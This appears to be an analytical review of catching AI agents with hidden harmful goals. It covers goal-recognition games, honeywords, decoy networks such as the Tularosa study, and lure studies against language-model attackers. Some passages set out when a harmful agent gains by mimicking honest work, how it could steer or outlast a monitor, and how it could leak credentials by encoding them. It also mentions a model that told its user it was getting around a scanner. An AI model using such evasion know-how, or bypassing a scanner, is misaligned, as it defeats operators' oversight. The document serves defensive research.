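where $f_\theta(s)$ is the chance that the observer guards the true target θ at that point. For example, let *d* be 1 and *q* be 10. A direct route of four steps, on which the observer guards the right target 80% of the time, costs the agent 36. A six-step detour that lowers this to 30% costs only 24, so the detour is worth taking. If each step costs 10 instead of 1, the direct route costs 72 and the detour 78, and the agent goes straight there.

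In one test with two equally likely targets, the observer's expected score was 30.0 without any changes to the map. Penalties on three connections raised it to 43.3 with an exact method and to 40.0 with a faster one, which repeatedly penalises the connection the agent is most likely to use and then works out how the agent would adapt. The observer also collects the penalty when the agent crosses a penalised connection, so some of the increase may come from the penalties themselves, and the gains don't measure earlier recognition. Ang and colleagues also left open whether an observer that remembers the agent's earlier moves could do better.

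*Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, by Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, presents a related game that focuses on lead time. The defender can commit limited resources early, on little evidence, or wait for more evidence and risk acting too late.

In the game that Ang and colleagues describe, the agent always attacks in the end, so penalising detours pushes it onto the direct route, where the observer can recognise it. Many real agents, however, can also choose to do nothing.

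### When hiding pays

Suppose that harm is worth 10 to an agent, and that getting caught prevents the harm and costs the agent 5. If the operator catches the agent with probability *p*, and hiding costs *c*, the attempt is worth

$$U = 10(1-p) - 5p - c = 10 - 15p - c$$

If the agent takes an open route, making no effort to hide, the operator catches it 80% of the time, so the attempt is worth −2 to the agent. Mimicking honest work lowers the catch rate to 20% and is worth 7 − *c*, where *c* is the payoff the agent gives up by mimicking. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent therefore mimics honest work if *c* is less than 7 and otherwise does nothing. It never takes the open route, whatever the value of *c*, because doing nothing is worth more.

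Making mimicry costly therefore deters this agent without revealing it. If the operator raises the cost from 3 to 8, the agent stops attempting harm, but the operator also loses the one-in-five chance of catching an attempt.

To bring the agent into the open, the operator has to leave it a revealing route that looks safe enough. The agent must believe that its chance of getting caught there is below two-thirds, or the route is worth less than doing nothing. The route must also beat mimicry, which requires

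$$p_{\text{open}} < \frac{3 + c}{15}$$

If mimicry carries a penalty of 3, the agent will take the open route only if it estimates the risk there at below 40%. The operator wants the real risk to be much higher, so the method depends on the agent underestimating it. A decoy is a tempting route that is riskier than the agent believes.

The result also depends on what the agent wants and what else it can do:

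| Situation | Open route | Mimicry | Doing nothing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry costs 3 | −2 | 4 | 0 | mimicry |
| Mimicry costs 8 | −2 | −1 | 0 | nothing |
| Mimicry costs 3, and the agent thinks the open route carries a 30% risk | 5.5 | 4 | 0 | open route |
| Mimicry costs 7, and the agent doesn't mind getting caught | 2 | 1 | 0 | open route |
| Mimicry costs 10, and doing nothing costs the agent 3 | −2 | −3 | −3 | open route |

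The fourth row may describe many of the agents that take forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI's model told its user that it was getting around a scanner, which an agent would not do if it expected to lose by being discovered. The last row describes an agent under pressure to act and is closest to the games in which the agent has to attack.

The example assumes that the agent estimates the odds, compares expected values and makes a single decision. An agent with many sessions ahead of it could wait for one with weaker monitoring. The example also holds the operator's catch rates fixed, but a competent operator would adjust them after learning how agents hide.

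### Observers who expect deception, intervene or learn

In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) solved a game in which the observer accounts for possible deception from the start. An attacker heads for one of two goals while a defender watches, and both know the odds, say 60% for goal A and 40% for goal B. At each step the attacker moves, then the defender permanently commits that step's resources to one of the goals. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal.

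The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching alone. Suppose a map allows deception, and 60 of 100 attackers want A while 40 want B. In rough terms, all 40 B attackers start along a route that could also lead to A, while 20 of the A attackers turn off early and the other 40 stay on the shared route. The attackers who stay on it are then 40 of each kind, so a defender who sees one of them can't do better than guess.

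The defender's best strategy is to allocate resources to A at each step with a probability equal to the new progress the attacker has just made towards A, divided by the length of the step. An attacker heading for A then faces the same expected resources as if the defender had known its goal all along. Deception neither helps nor hurts that attacker, so it is willing to vary its route, which helps hide attackers heading for B.

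On a 10-by-10 grid, this defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal. A naive defender, who assumed the attacker's movements were not deceptive, placed 11.0. The loss is small, but the attackers in this comparison kept to their equilibrium routes. An attacker who knew the defender was naive might have done better.

Rostobaya and colleagues then generated 200 random maps at each of several obstacle densities. More obstacles reduced the average benefit of deception but made it vary more from map to map. Obstacles helped the attacker when they kept the routes together for longer and helped the defender when they split the routes early. This is good evidence for the central idea of goal recognition design, since the idea holds even against an agent that plans around the observer. Ambiguity worked better than exaggeration, though neither matched the equilibrium strategy.

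The observer that Suttle and colleagues studied can change the map while the agent is on its way. It chooses one obstacle from a list, picking the one it expects to cost the agent most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \sum_G b(G)\,J_i(G)$$

where *b(G)* is its belief that the agent is heading for *G*, and $J_i(G)$ is the cost of getting there once obstacle *i* is in place. An agent that can predict this choice can steer it. On one test map the agent feinted to the right, towards a spot where an obstacle would leave the shortest route to its real goal open.

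Suttle and colleagues identify a "critical deception window" in which small movements sharply change the observer's belief and an obstacle makes the journey much longer. The window covered steps 1 to 5 on one map and steps 19 to 30 on the other. During it, their deceptive agents generally took shorter paths to the goal than agents using older deception methods, and did about as well as or better than a cautious planner that prepared for the worst obstacle. Results outside the window were mixed.

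This is a risk for any operator who plans to withdraw tools from suspicious runs, because an agent could draw suspicion towards a tool it doesn't need in order to keep the one it does. The observer in these tests was unusually easy to mislead, though, because it never suspected that the agent was deceiving it.

Cao and colleagues used an observer that learned from earlier rounds. Their agent crossed large grids with five possible goals for 400 consecutive rounds. The observer, a small neural network trained beforehand on honest routes, saw roughly the first half of each route and estimated the goal. After each round, the observer received the full route and the true goal and updated itself, and the agent received the observer's prediction.

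Agents with a fixed style of deception did well at first, but the observer gradually learned to recognise their routes. An agent that adjusted after every round also became less effective, because it was always responding to the previous version of the observer. The most successful agent also revised the starting point for its adjustments every two rounds, to anticipate how the observer would change. It stayed hidden longest, but took slightly longer paths. In a variant where pirates chased the agent to its predicted goal, capture rates rose for every kind of agent as the observer gained experience, but most slowly for this one.

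Both the agent and the observer received feedback that they might not get in practice. An operator rarely learns the true goal of an agent that has successfully hidden it, so a real observer would learn more slowly. But the operator can also keep the monitor's verdicts from the agent, including during training, so that it lacks the information it needs to adapt.

### Incentives that separate types of agent

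An observer can also make some routes more attractive instead of making others harder. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) place small rewards in the environment so that different types of agent go different ways. They compare this to an exam whose questions separate strong students from weak ones. Every agent sees the same rewards, but they change some types' behaviour more than others' because the types have different preferences or abilities.

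The observer chooses the rewards *x* to minimise

$$H(T \mid O) + \lambda h(x)$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's type *T* given the observations *O*, which measures how uncertain the observer remains after watching. The second is the cost of the rewards, weighted by λ.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with five equally common types of agent and sensors that missed 5% of what they should have detected. Without added rewards, three of the types behaved so similarly that the observer mostly took them all for one type. Overall, it identified the right type 28.7% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Adding rewards at 20 cells raised its accuracy to 57.1% and reduced its remaining uncertainty from 2.05 bits to 0.87.

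The added rewards doubled the identification rate, but the agents had no reason to hide. Each pursued the best combination of its own goals and the added rewards, and nothing happened to it once the observer knew its type. A harmful agent that understood the purpose of a reward could pass it up and copy an honest agent. In the payoff example where mimicry lowers the agent's payoff by 3, the observer would have to add more than 6 to the value of the open route before the agent preferred it. Such incentives should work best on agents that don't know or don't care what the observer is testing.

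### From grids to language-model agents

The biggest difference between a grid and an AI agent's workplace is how much extra effort a detour takes. Rostobaya and colleagues note that physical movement puts hard limits on deception, while an attacker in a computer network can send false signals with little effort. A coding agent that finishes its assigned job before stealing a key has excellent cover for almost no extra effort, because it had to do the job anyway. In the payoff example, that puts *c* close to zero and the value of mimicry close to 7.

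An operator could make mimicry harder by limiting a job's steps or time, which works like a smaller detour budget. But honest agents also retry and explore, so a tight limit would stop useful work. Catching more mimics is probably better. If the operator catches 50% of them instead of 20%, free mimicry is worth 2.5 instead of 7, and at catch rates above two-thirds it is no longer worth attempting. This requires checks on the harmful step itself, because everything before it looks like honest work.

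The agents in these models also have knowledge that a language model may lack. They know the map and calculate a best response, and Suttle and colleagues' agents also know how the observer draws its conclusions. A language-model agent has to guess its chance of getting caught from what it can see of its environment. It may guess badly, or recognise that it is in a test and behave well for that reason. The 57% identification rate and the other figures from these grids are not forecasts for language models.

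The results that depend least on exact calculation are more likely to carry over. A deceptive agent can exploit an observer who assumes honest behaviour, and a fixed disguise is easier to recognise when the observer can learn from past cases. The effect of making mimicry require more effort is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the agent would rather take a risk or do nothing.

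## Decoy passwords and files in computer security

When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the log shows a correct username and password, just as it does when the owner logs in. The thief needs no extra effort to imitate the owner, and checking the password more closely can't reveal the theft.

A decoy, such as a fake password, adds an action to the environment that nobody has a legitimate reason to take. Using the decoy therefore distinguishes a thief from the owner. This works only because the owner knows which password is real and the thief doesn't, so a decoy does nothing against an insider who also knows.

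### Honeywords

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the idea to every account on a system. Most systems store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Someone who steals the file of hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Many passwords are weak enough for this to work, and Juels and Rivest assume that the thief recovers most or all of the passwords.

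Their remedy is to store several passwords for each user, of which only one is real. They recommend 20. The other 19 are honeywords, fakes written to look like something the user might have chosen. The scheme works as follows:

1. When a user sets a password, the system generates 19 honeywords, shuffles all 20 words and stores their hashes. It sends the position of the real one, say 7, to a separate and better protected computer called the honeychecker. The main system keeps no record of the position.
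2. When someone tries to log in, the system hashes the word they typed and looks for it among the user's 20. If it isn't there, the login fails like any other wrong password, and no alarm goes off.
3. If the word is there, the system sends its position to the honeychecker.
4. The honeychecker compares that position with the one it holds. If they match, the login goes ahead. If they don't, it raises an alarm, and the operator can lock the account, trace the connection or let the intruder into an isolated copy of the system.

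The honest user never sees the honeywords. A thief who has recovered all 20 words has a 95% chance of picking a honeyword and setting off the alarm. Breaking into the honeychecker alone gains the thief nothing, since it holds only positions. A thief who gets both the file and the positions can log in unnoticed, but that is no worse than having no honeywords.

The scheme works even on a thief who has read the paper, because the thief knows that 19 words are fake but not which ones. But that thief may decide not to log in. With the payoffs used in the previous section, where harm is worth 10 and getting caught is worth −5, a 95% risk of getting caught gives the login an expected value of −4.25. The accounts then stay safe, but the operator never learns that someone has the file.

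Fairly poor honeywords can still reveal large-scale theft. Juels and Rivest suggest that even a 25% chance of detection per account might be enough. At that rate, a thief who tried ten accounts would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of setting off at least one alarm.

### When the fakes look fake

The 5% figure holds only if the real password doesn't stand out. Juels and Rivest give the example of "57\*flavors" stored beside "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz", where anyone can see which one a person chose. In general, let *U(x)* be the chance that a user would choose the word *x*, and *G(x)* the chance that the honeyword generator would produce it. The thief's best guess is the word with the highest ratio:

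$$R(x) = \frac{U(x)}{G(x)}$$

A physicist might well choose "NewtonSaid:F=ma", but a generator would almost never produce it, so its ratio is enormous.

One remedy is for the system to give each user three random digits to add to the end of their password. The honeywords differ from the real password only in those digits. The thief's chance of picking the real password is then exactly one in 20, but users must remember three more digits.

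The other remedy is a better honeyword generator. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 write honeywords and ran an existing attack tool on them. The tool picked out the real password 15.15% of the time, compared with a reported 29.29% for honeywords made by Juels and Rivest's methods. A thief who followed the tool's first choice would set off the alarm about 85% of the time instead of 71%, though both figures are well short of 95%.

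Honeywords that closely resemble the real password fool thieves better, but an honest user is also more likely to type one by mistake. Juels and Rivest propose making the number endings differ by multiples of 13, so that getting one digit wrong or swapping two digits never turns the password into a honeyword.

Someone who has learned a user's password by phishing can still set off the alarm on purpose by typing variations of it until one matches a honeyword. If the honeywords differ from the password only in two digits, each guess has a 19% chance of matching one. With three digits, the chance is about 2%. If an operator forced everyone to change passwords after a single alarm, pranksters could easily disrupt the system.

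### Decoy files and fake keys

Decoys are much older than honeywords. Juels and Rivest describe them as an age-old practice in intelligence work, and by 2013 companies were planting bogus credit card numbers to find out where their data leaked. Administrators also set up fake user accounts, though a thief could sometimes tell an invented user from a real one. In *PHANTOM*, Weinberg (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalising the honeytoken, which can be a fake account, file, database record or credential. The word "honeyword" comes from Kamouflage, a 2010 design that hid a user's list of passwords among fake lists. Canarytokens, an online service, later offered ready-made decoy documents and web addresses.

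Decoys differ in what triggers their alarm. Reti and colleagues describe a fake invoice that raises an alarm when someone opens it, and a fake settings file that appears to reveal a weakness and raises an alarm when someone tries to exploit that weakness. A website's operator can also list a non-existent folder among the pages they ask search engines to skip, and watch for anyone who requests it. A fake access key usually raises an alarm when someone tries to use it.

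An alarm triggered by opening a decoy file gives earlier warning than one triggered by using a decoy key, but harmless activity is more likely to set it off. A backup program opens every file it copies, but it doesn't need to log in with any keys they contain.

Weinberg argues that ready-made decoys are easy to spot because they lack an organisation's own details, such as its server names and account naming conventions. This is plausible, but *PHANTOM* doesn't test it on people. Its "human acceptance" score, which rises from 6% for template decoys to 100% for tailored ones, comes from a formula that gives decoys a higher score for including the details that tailoring adds.

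### How many decoys it takes

Suppose *m* decoys and *r* real items look alike, and a thief tries them in random order. Each item is equally likely to come first, so the chance that the thief touches a decoy before any real item is

$$P = \frac{m}{m+r}$$

With nine decoys and one real key, the chance that a thief tries a decoy first is 9/10, or 90%. Honeywords use 19 decoys and one real password, which makes the chance 95%. If the company has ten real keys and nine decoys, the chance is only 9/19, or 47%. But if the thief needs one particular key out of the ten and can't tell which it is, the chance of trying a decoy before finding it is still 90%.

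Now suppose the thief recognises each decoy 80% of the time and skips it. Of the nine decoys, some number *K* still look real, and the thief tries one of these before the real key with probability *K*/(*K* + 1). The chance of each value of *K* follows from nine independent trials with a 20% chance each:

| Decoys that still look real | Chance of this | Chance the thief tries a decoy first | Product |
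|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.2% | 1/2 | 15.1% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 2/3 | 20.1% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 3/4 | 13.2% |
| 4 or more | 8.6% | about 4/5 | 6.9% |

The products add up to about 55%. For one real item there is also a formula, where *q* is the chance that a decoy passes for real:

$$P = 1 - \frac{1-(1-q)^{m+1}}{(m+1)\,q} = 1 - \frac{1-0.8^{10}}{10 \times 0.2} \approx 0.554$$

The fraction is the average of 1/(*K* + 1), the thief's chance of trying the real key first. Replacing *K* with the average number of convincing decoys, 1.8, would give a 64% chance that the thief tries a decoy first. That is too high because it doesn't account for the 13% of cases in which the thief recognizes all nine decoys as fake.

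Getting back to 90% by adding decoys would take 49 of them. Making the nine more convincing, so that the thief recognises only half, would raise the chance to 80%.

The calculation also assumes that the thief judges each decoy separately. If all nine came from the same template, a thief who knew how to spot one would recognise them all. Suppose 80% of thieves can do this and the rest recognise none. The average recognition rate is still 80%, but the chance of catching a thief drops to 0.2 × 90%, or 18%. Varied decoys are therefore much more effective than copies of one design.

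### The Tularosa study

None of this establishes what skilled people do when they meet decoys. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, in *The Tularosa Study*, designed a controlled experiment to find out. The participants were professional red teamers, who attack networks to test their security. Each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated office network with 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also had 50 decoy machines. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but nobody could break into them. One group with decoys and one without were warned that "there may be deception on the network."

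*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 people. The attack in the second row of the table uses EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw that the researchers had left open on several machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
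| People | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| People seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes to first decoy alarm, average | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoy alarms, average | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

People in the decoy groups made less progress. They aimed commands at an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 in the groups without decoys, and sent 25% less data to real machines. Everyone in the decoy groups set off a decoy alarm before reporting that they had broken into a real machine.

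That last result mostly shows that intruders scan networks. Attackers usually begin by scanning the whole network, and a single packet sent to a decoy was enough to set off an alarm, so the attackers couldn't avoid the decoys. The decoys didn't particularly attract them, however. Of the commands that included a machine's address, 52% included a decoy's, which is about what random choice would produce, since half the machines were decoys.

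*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier pilot in which decoys attracted attackers much more strongly. A team of three who didn't know about the decoys targeted the machines that looked weakest. Decoys were 19% of the machines but received 83% of the attacks. When these attacks failed, the team blamed their tools or their own typing.

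The group with both decoys and the warning made the least progress, although many security specialists assume that decoys work only if attackers don't know about them. Some of the group's members went looking for the deception, which explains why they set off alarms sooner. Only one person in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

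For an observer trying to judge intent, though, the warning had mixed results. It raised the number of alarms, but most of the increase came from scans and single packets. Half as many people tried to log in to a decoy, which is much harder to do innocently. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues see this drop as lost progress by the attackers. The attackers could equally have been more cautious, and in either case the operator gets fewer of the most informative alarms.

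A detailed warning may be worse for the operator. In the pilot's last round, the team received the decoy system's user guide and avoided setting off alarms, although they had to use slower methods and stop sending packets. In the main study, warning people about decoys when there were none made no statistically significant difference, though some blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there.

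The 2021 paper's statistics call for some care, partly because it tests many measures and omits comparisons that were not significant. Several of the differences only just pass the usual threshold of 0.05, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.047, and the difference in stolen files narrowly misses it. In the group with neither decoys nor a warning, 53% tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% in the group with both. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0034 for this difference, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.034. The decoys also doubled the number of machines to search, and no group had 50 extra real machines for comparison, so some of the delay may be due to the larger network.

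Similarly, in the Moonraker study, which used deception inside individual computers, fewer people finished the task when deception was present, and those who did took longer. Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the Tularosa data in *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers* and found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The way the task was framed also appeared to reduce how much attackers interacted with the network's machines. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) released data from three more experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers working for two eight-hour days.

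### False alarms and upkeep

The main attraction of decoys is their supposedly very low false alarm rate, which matters more than a high catch rate when harmful sessions are rare. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues write that decoy alarms produce few false positives "by design", because no legitimate user or service would interact with a decoy. The Tularosa study couldn't test this reasoning because its simulated network had no real users who could set off a false alarm.

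The head of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, told ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* that decoys on working networks sometimes need careful tuning because an organisation's own automated systems set them off. An inventory program that scans the network, for example, would touch every decoy machine in the Tularosa design. The claim of a very low false-alarm rate is most convincing for honeywords and fake keys, which someone must enter or use to raise an alarm, and least convincing for decoys that react to a single packet or to someone opening a file.

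Curious employees also set off alarms. Someone who comes across a file that seems to list everyone's salary may open it without planning to steal anything. The alarm correctly flags an access that no task required, but it is poor evidence of a harmful goal. A more tempting file would catch more thieves but also more curious colleagues. Honeywords largely avoid this problem because ordinary users never see them.

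The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been testing decoys in trials with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, and the early results were positive, according to Briefly's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics*. Briefly's *NCSC finds cyber deception tools work, if deployed right* also quotes the agency's warning that badly configured decoys can miss threats, create openings for attackers or give a false sense of security, and that keeping them aligned "requires ongoing effort". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reported that nine in ten organisations preferred not to advertise their decoys, although the trials also found evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company uses them.

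Much of the upkeep goes into preventing decoys from becoming stale. Ferguson-Walter describes simple decoys as cheap and easy to deploy, and planting a fake key takes very little work. But if a company replaces its real keys every three months and leaves the fake ones alone, an attacker can identify all the fakes by their age. This resembles the 18% case above, where one sign exposes every decoy, and the company may take the lack of alarms to mean that nobody is stealing keys.

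## Decoys tested on AI attackers

Participants in the human studies slowed down, blamed their tools and sometimes became suspicious of real machines. An AI agent attacking a network chooses each command based on the output of earlier commands, so a defender who controls some of that output can influence the agent's reasoning by planting false information as well as fake passwords.

### Lures built for language models

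Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, designed 15 ways to exploit this. Some hide real weaknesses, some expose the agent, and others waste its time or stop it. For example, models stopped looking for flaws when they read a planted log entry about an update that had supposedly dealt with every known one. Agents also tended to follow one lead to the end before trying another. In all 20 trials on a file server, an agent worked its way down a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names. Agents often followed a link even when its address included "this is a trap".

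For the main test, the researchers planted lures in 4,233 items of 17 kinds, such as file names, web pages and configuration files. They showed these to three attack tools, each running on four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B). The lures worked between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. For most techniques, though, a lure counted as having worked once the false information ended up in the agent's notes, so these rates don't measure how often a decoy would expose an attacker.

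Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines, using one of the tools with GPT-4o. They ran the tool on each machine three times without lures and three times with ten lures planted. It broke in during 14 of the 33 runs without lures and none of the 33 with them. The researchers describe this as a 100% success rate for the lures, but the tool never broke into four of the machines even without lures, so only the other seven could show whether the lures worked. The test measured whether the lures stopped the agent, not how early they revealed it.

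### What the security companies measured

Horizon3 and Thinkst, which both sell security products, each reported in 2026 that AI agents readily fall for decoys. Horizon3's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. The researchers gave 21 models 174 short texts that an attacker might see, such as file listings and web server logs. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. They gave 10,962 answers, an average of three per text from each model, which the researchers compared with answers from 47 people in an earlier study.

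The models marked planted bait for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the people. In 73.4% of cases, a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible trap and the model attacked a trap anyway. Suspicion led the models to avoid traps only 20% of the time.

These percentages come from marks the models made on a questionnaire. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, with a fixed prompt and no memory or tools. Marking a suspicious line had no consequences for the model. An agent that might lose its access by trying a fake key could behave differently.

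It is also unclear how often the models attacked decoys they had recognised. One model called a file named passwords.txt an obvious honeypot, meaning a decoy for attackers, and attacked it anyway. But in another of Horizon3's examples, the model flagged some decoy headers and then attacked a different planted line. If the 73.4% includes many answers like the second, it overstates how often models attack something they have recognised as a trap.

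The claim that recognising traps hardly predicts avoiding them rests on a rank correlation of 0.08 across 21 models. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and took the bait 68% of the time. The correlation compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether any one model is more careful when it is suspicious. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5.

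The models identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people, so they may simply have marked more lines of every kind. Decoys made people 22% less likely to target real weaknesses but had no such statistically significant effect on the models. An agent can attack both the decoy and the real target, so the decoy gives early warning only if the agent tries it first.

Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy web service that greets visiting agents and offers to help them. Once an agent responds, the service asks about its plans, user name and machine. On Thinkst's test networks, agents running on a range of open and frontier models set off the decoys "100% of the time". Thinkst doesn't report the number of runs or the false alarm rate, but promises to describe the test networks later. Contact with the service is weak evidence of intent, much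 like the scans in the Tularosa study. The agent's answers aren't reliable evidence either, since one agent made up the login key it gave.

Tracebit, which also sells decoys, reports a test of five models in 152 attack runs in a cloud environment. The company planted a fake secret containing text meant to make the model refuse to continue. This reduced the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator access from 57% to 5%. No run completed an attack without setting off a decoy alarm. Thinkst, however, doubts that provoking refusals will work in the long term, because it expects real attackers to use models without refusal safeguards.

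### A decoy in the attacker's path

*Optional Traps*, by the independent researcher Ghifiardi (2026), tested whether decoys add anything once the operator has fixed the underlying weakness. The target was a mock service that protected its records with a key but leaked the key on a debugging page. In two exploratory sessions, a small model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored a fake backup file and a fake internal service. It read the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests.

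The decoy calculations in the previous section assumed that a thief tries items in random order. But an agent that already has a working key has no reason to try anything else, so more decoys elsewhere wouldn't help.

Ghifiardi then put a fake key on the debugging page in place of the real one. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each:

| Debugging page | Agent exported the records | Operator detected and blocked the agent |
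|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented the theft, and the decoy helped detect the attack. If the experiment had not included a version without the debugging page, the decoy would have appeared to prevent the theft as well. The detection rate is encouraging, but Ghifiardi told the agent where to look, and the results may not hold for larger models or real services.

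### When the operator's own agent touches a decoy

When an operator's own agent touches a decoy, the operator has to find out why, whereas with an outside agent the operator only needs to know that it is there. *Honeypots for AI Agents* describes agents that collect credentials because nothing limits their access, agents that follow instructions hidden in a file or web page, and agents whose model or software someone has tampered with. A model may also have developed a harmful goal without outside interference.

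In one of Ghifiardi's later tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still visited the debugging page, chose the "leaked" key over its own and lost its access. In another, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Two sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but the first shows that honest agents sometimes use decoys.

Hidden instructions are the best-studied of these causes. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) gave agents three fake tools, with names such as "exfiltrate data to attacker server", and five fake credentials. They also checked the values the agents passed to real tools against a list of approved ones, such as known bank accounts. They ran 512 attacks on each of four models, in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work.

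The system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini, with no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs. But most detections came from the approved list, which fired 120 times on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 15 for the fake tools. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests because the agents had no files to browse. The 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini are hard to reconcile with a later comparison in the paper, which records no successful attacks in 512 undefended runs of the same model.

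There were no false alarms in 485 runs, which is promising, but that is too few runs to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 0.79%. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, that rate would produce about 79 false alarms for every harmful session.

### Fake credentials in an agent's context

An agent's context is all the text its model can see while working, including instructions and retrieved documents. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, put fake credentials in the context and kept the real ones in the software that runs the agent's tools. The agent can do its job without repeating any credential, so a fake one in its output is a sign of a leak.

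The fake credentials come from a statistical model of what real ones look like. If an attacker can't tell them apart, the chance of catching a leak depends on the share of fakes, as with other decoys, and on how often the detector misses a fake in the output. With nine fakes, one real credential and a 1% miss rate, the chance is about 89%, compared with 90% for a detector that never misses. If the context contains no real credentials, a leak goes uncaught only when the detector misses a fake.

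An agent can avoid a text search by encoding the credential or leaking it a little at a time. Chauhan and Revankar therefore added two other detectors. The first compares the numerical activity inside the model just before it answers with the activity on harmless requests. In a controlled test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it ranked a random credential-seeking prompt above a random harmless one 99.8% of the time. The second detector estimates how much secret information each answer gives away, adds up the estimates over the conversation, and blocks further answers once the total reaches a limit.

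Searching the output for fake credentials caught 30% of single-turn attacks with no false alarms. The full system caught 94% and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. In 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, the running total caught 90% of the slow leaks, while searching for fake credentials alone caught 6%.

The prototype's biggest gap is that it checks only the text the agent writes, and many agents use credentials mainly in tool commands. It would miss the coding agent that sends a key to an outside server. The tests also leave out tampering with the software around the model. A short conversation can end before the running total reaches its limit, and an attacker can reset the total by starting a new conversation. Operators who reach the model only through a company's online service can't read the model's internal activity.

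### Separating mistakes from harmful intent

Operators can rule out some innocent explanations by placing decoys carefully. In the coding example, an honest agent might try a fake key from the configuration file if its own key failed. To use a fake key from another team's section of the vault, an agent would have to depart from its task deliberately. But a harmful agent with an easier route would skip that key, as in Ghifiardi's early sessions. A decoy therefore works best at a step that only the harmful plan needs.

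A note beside the key could also state that only the billing team may use it. An agent that used the key anyway would be ignoring an explicit limit, which is much harder to explain as eagerness. But the note might also deter an agent that was trying to hide its goal, so operators would need to test different wordings on both honest and harmful agents. Similarly, the obviously malicious tool names in *AgentShield* avoid confusing honest agents, but an agent with its own plan would have little reason to use those tools.

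Hidden instructions should leave evidence in what the agent read before it touched the decoy. If the operator puts a different fake key in each location, the key that triggers the alarm shows where the agent found it. The operator can then rerun the session without the outside content and see whether the agent still takes the key. MELON, a detector that Rassul and Rashid discuss, makes a similar comparison for every session. This doubles the computation and has a false alarm rate of 9.28%, so rerunning only the sessions that set off a decoy makes more sense.

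None of this fully separates an over-eager agent from one with a harmful goal. The agent's next action may help distinguish them, since trying the key on the service it was asked to repair is less worrying than sending the key elsewhere and deleting the log. Ghifiardi recommends an easily reversed response, such as the 15-minute suspension used in the tests.

### Agents that expect decoys

In Horizon3's study, models took the bait at rates of 61% to 92%, and frontier models were not clearly better at avoiding it. Lures that contain planted instructions may be losing their effect, though. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that adding them to lures usually made the lures less effective, partly because the models recognised the manipulation.

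They also tested GPT-4o agents that knew about the lures:

| Attacker's preparation | Lures that still worked | Harmless items mistaken for lures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – |
| Examples of similar lures | 74% | 8% |
| Instructions to watch for the lures | 1% | 94% |
| Extra training on lures | 11% | 49% |
| Several detectors voting | 14% | 25% |

The agents that avoided nearly all the decoys also avoided so much harmless material that they would have struggled to attack anything. This suggests that decoys lose little of their effectiveness when an attacker is warned about them, provided the decoys are hard to recognise.

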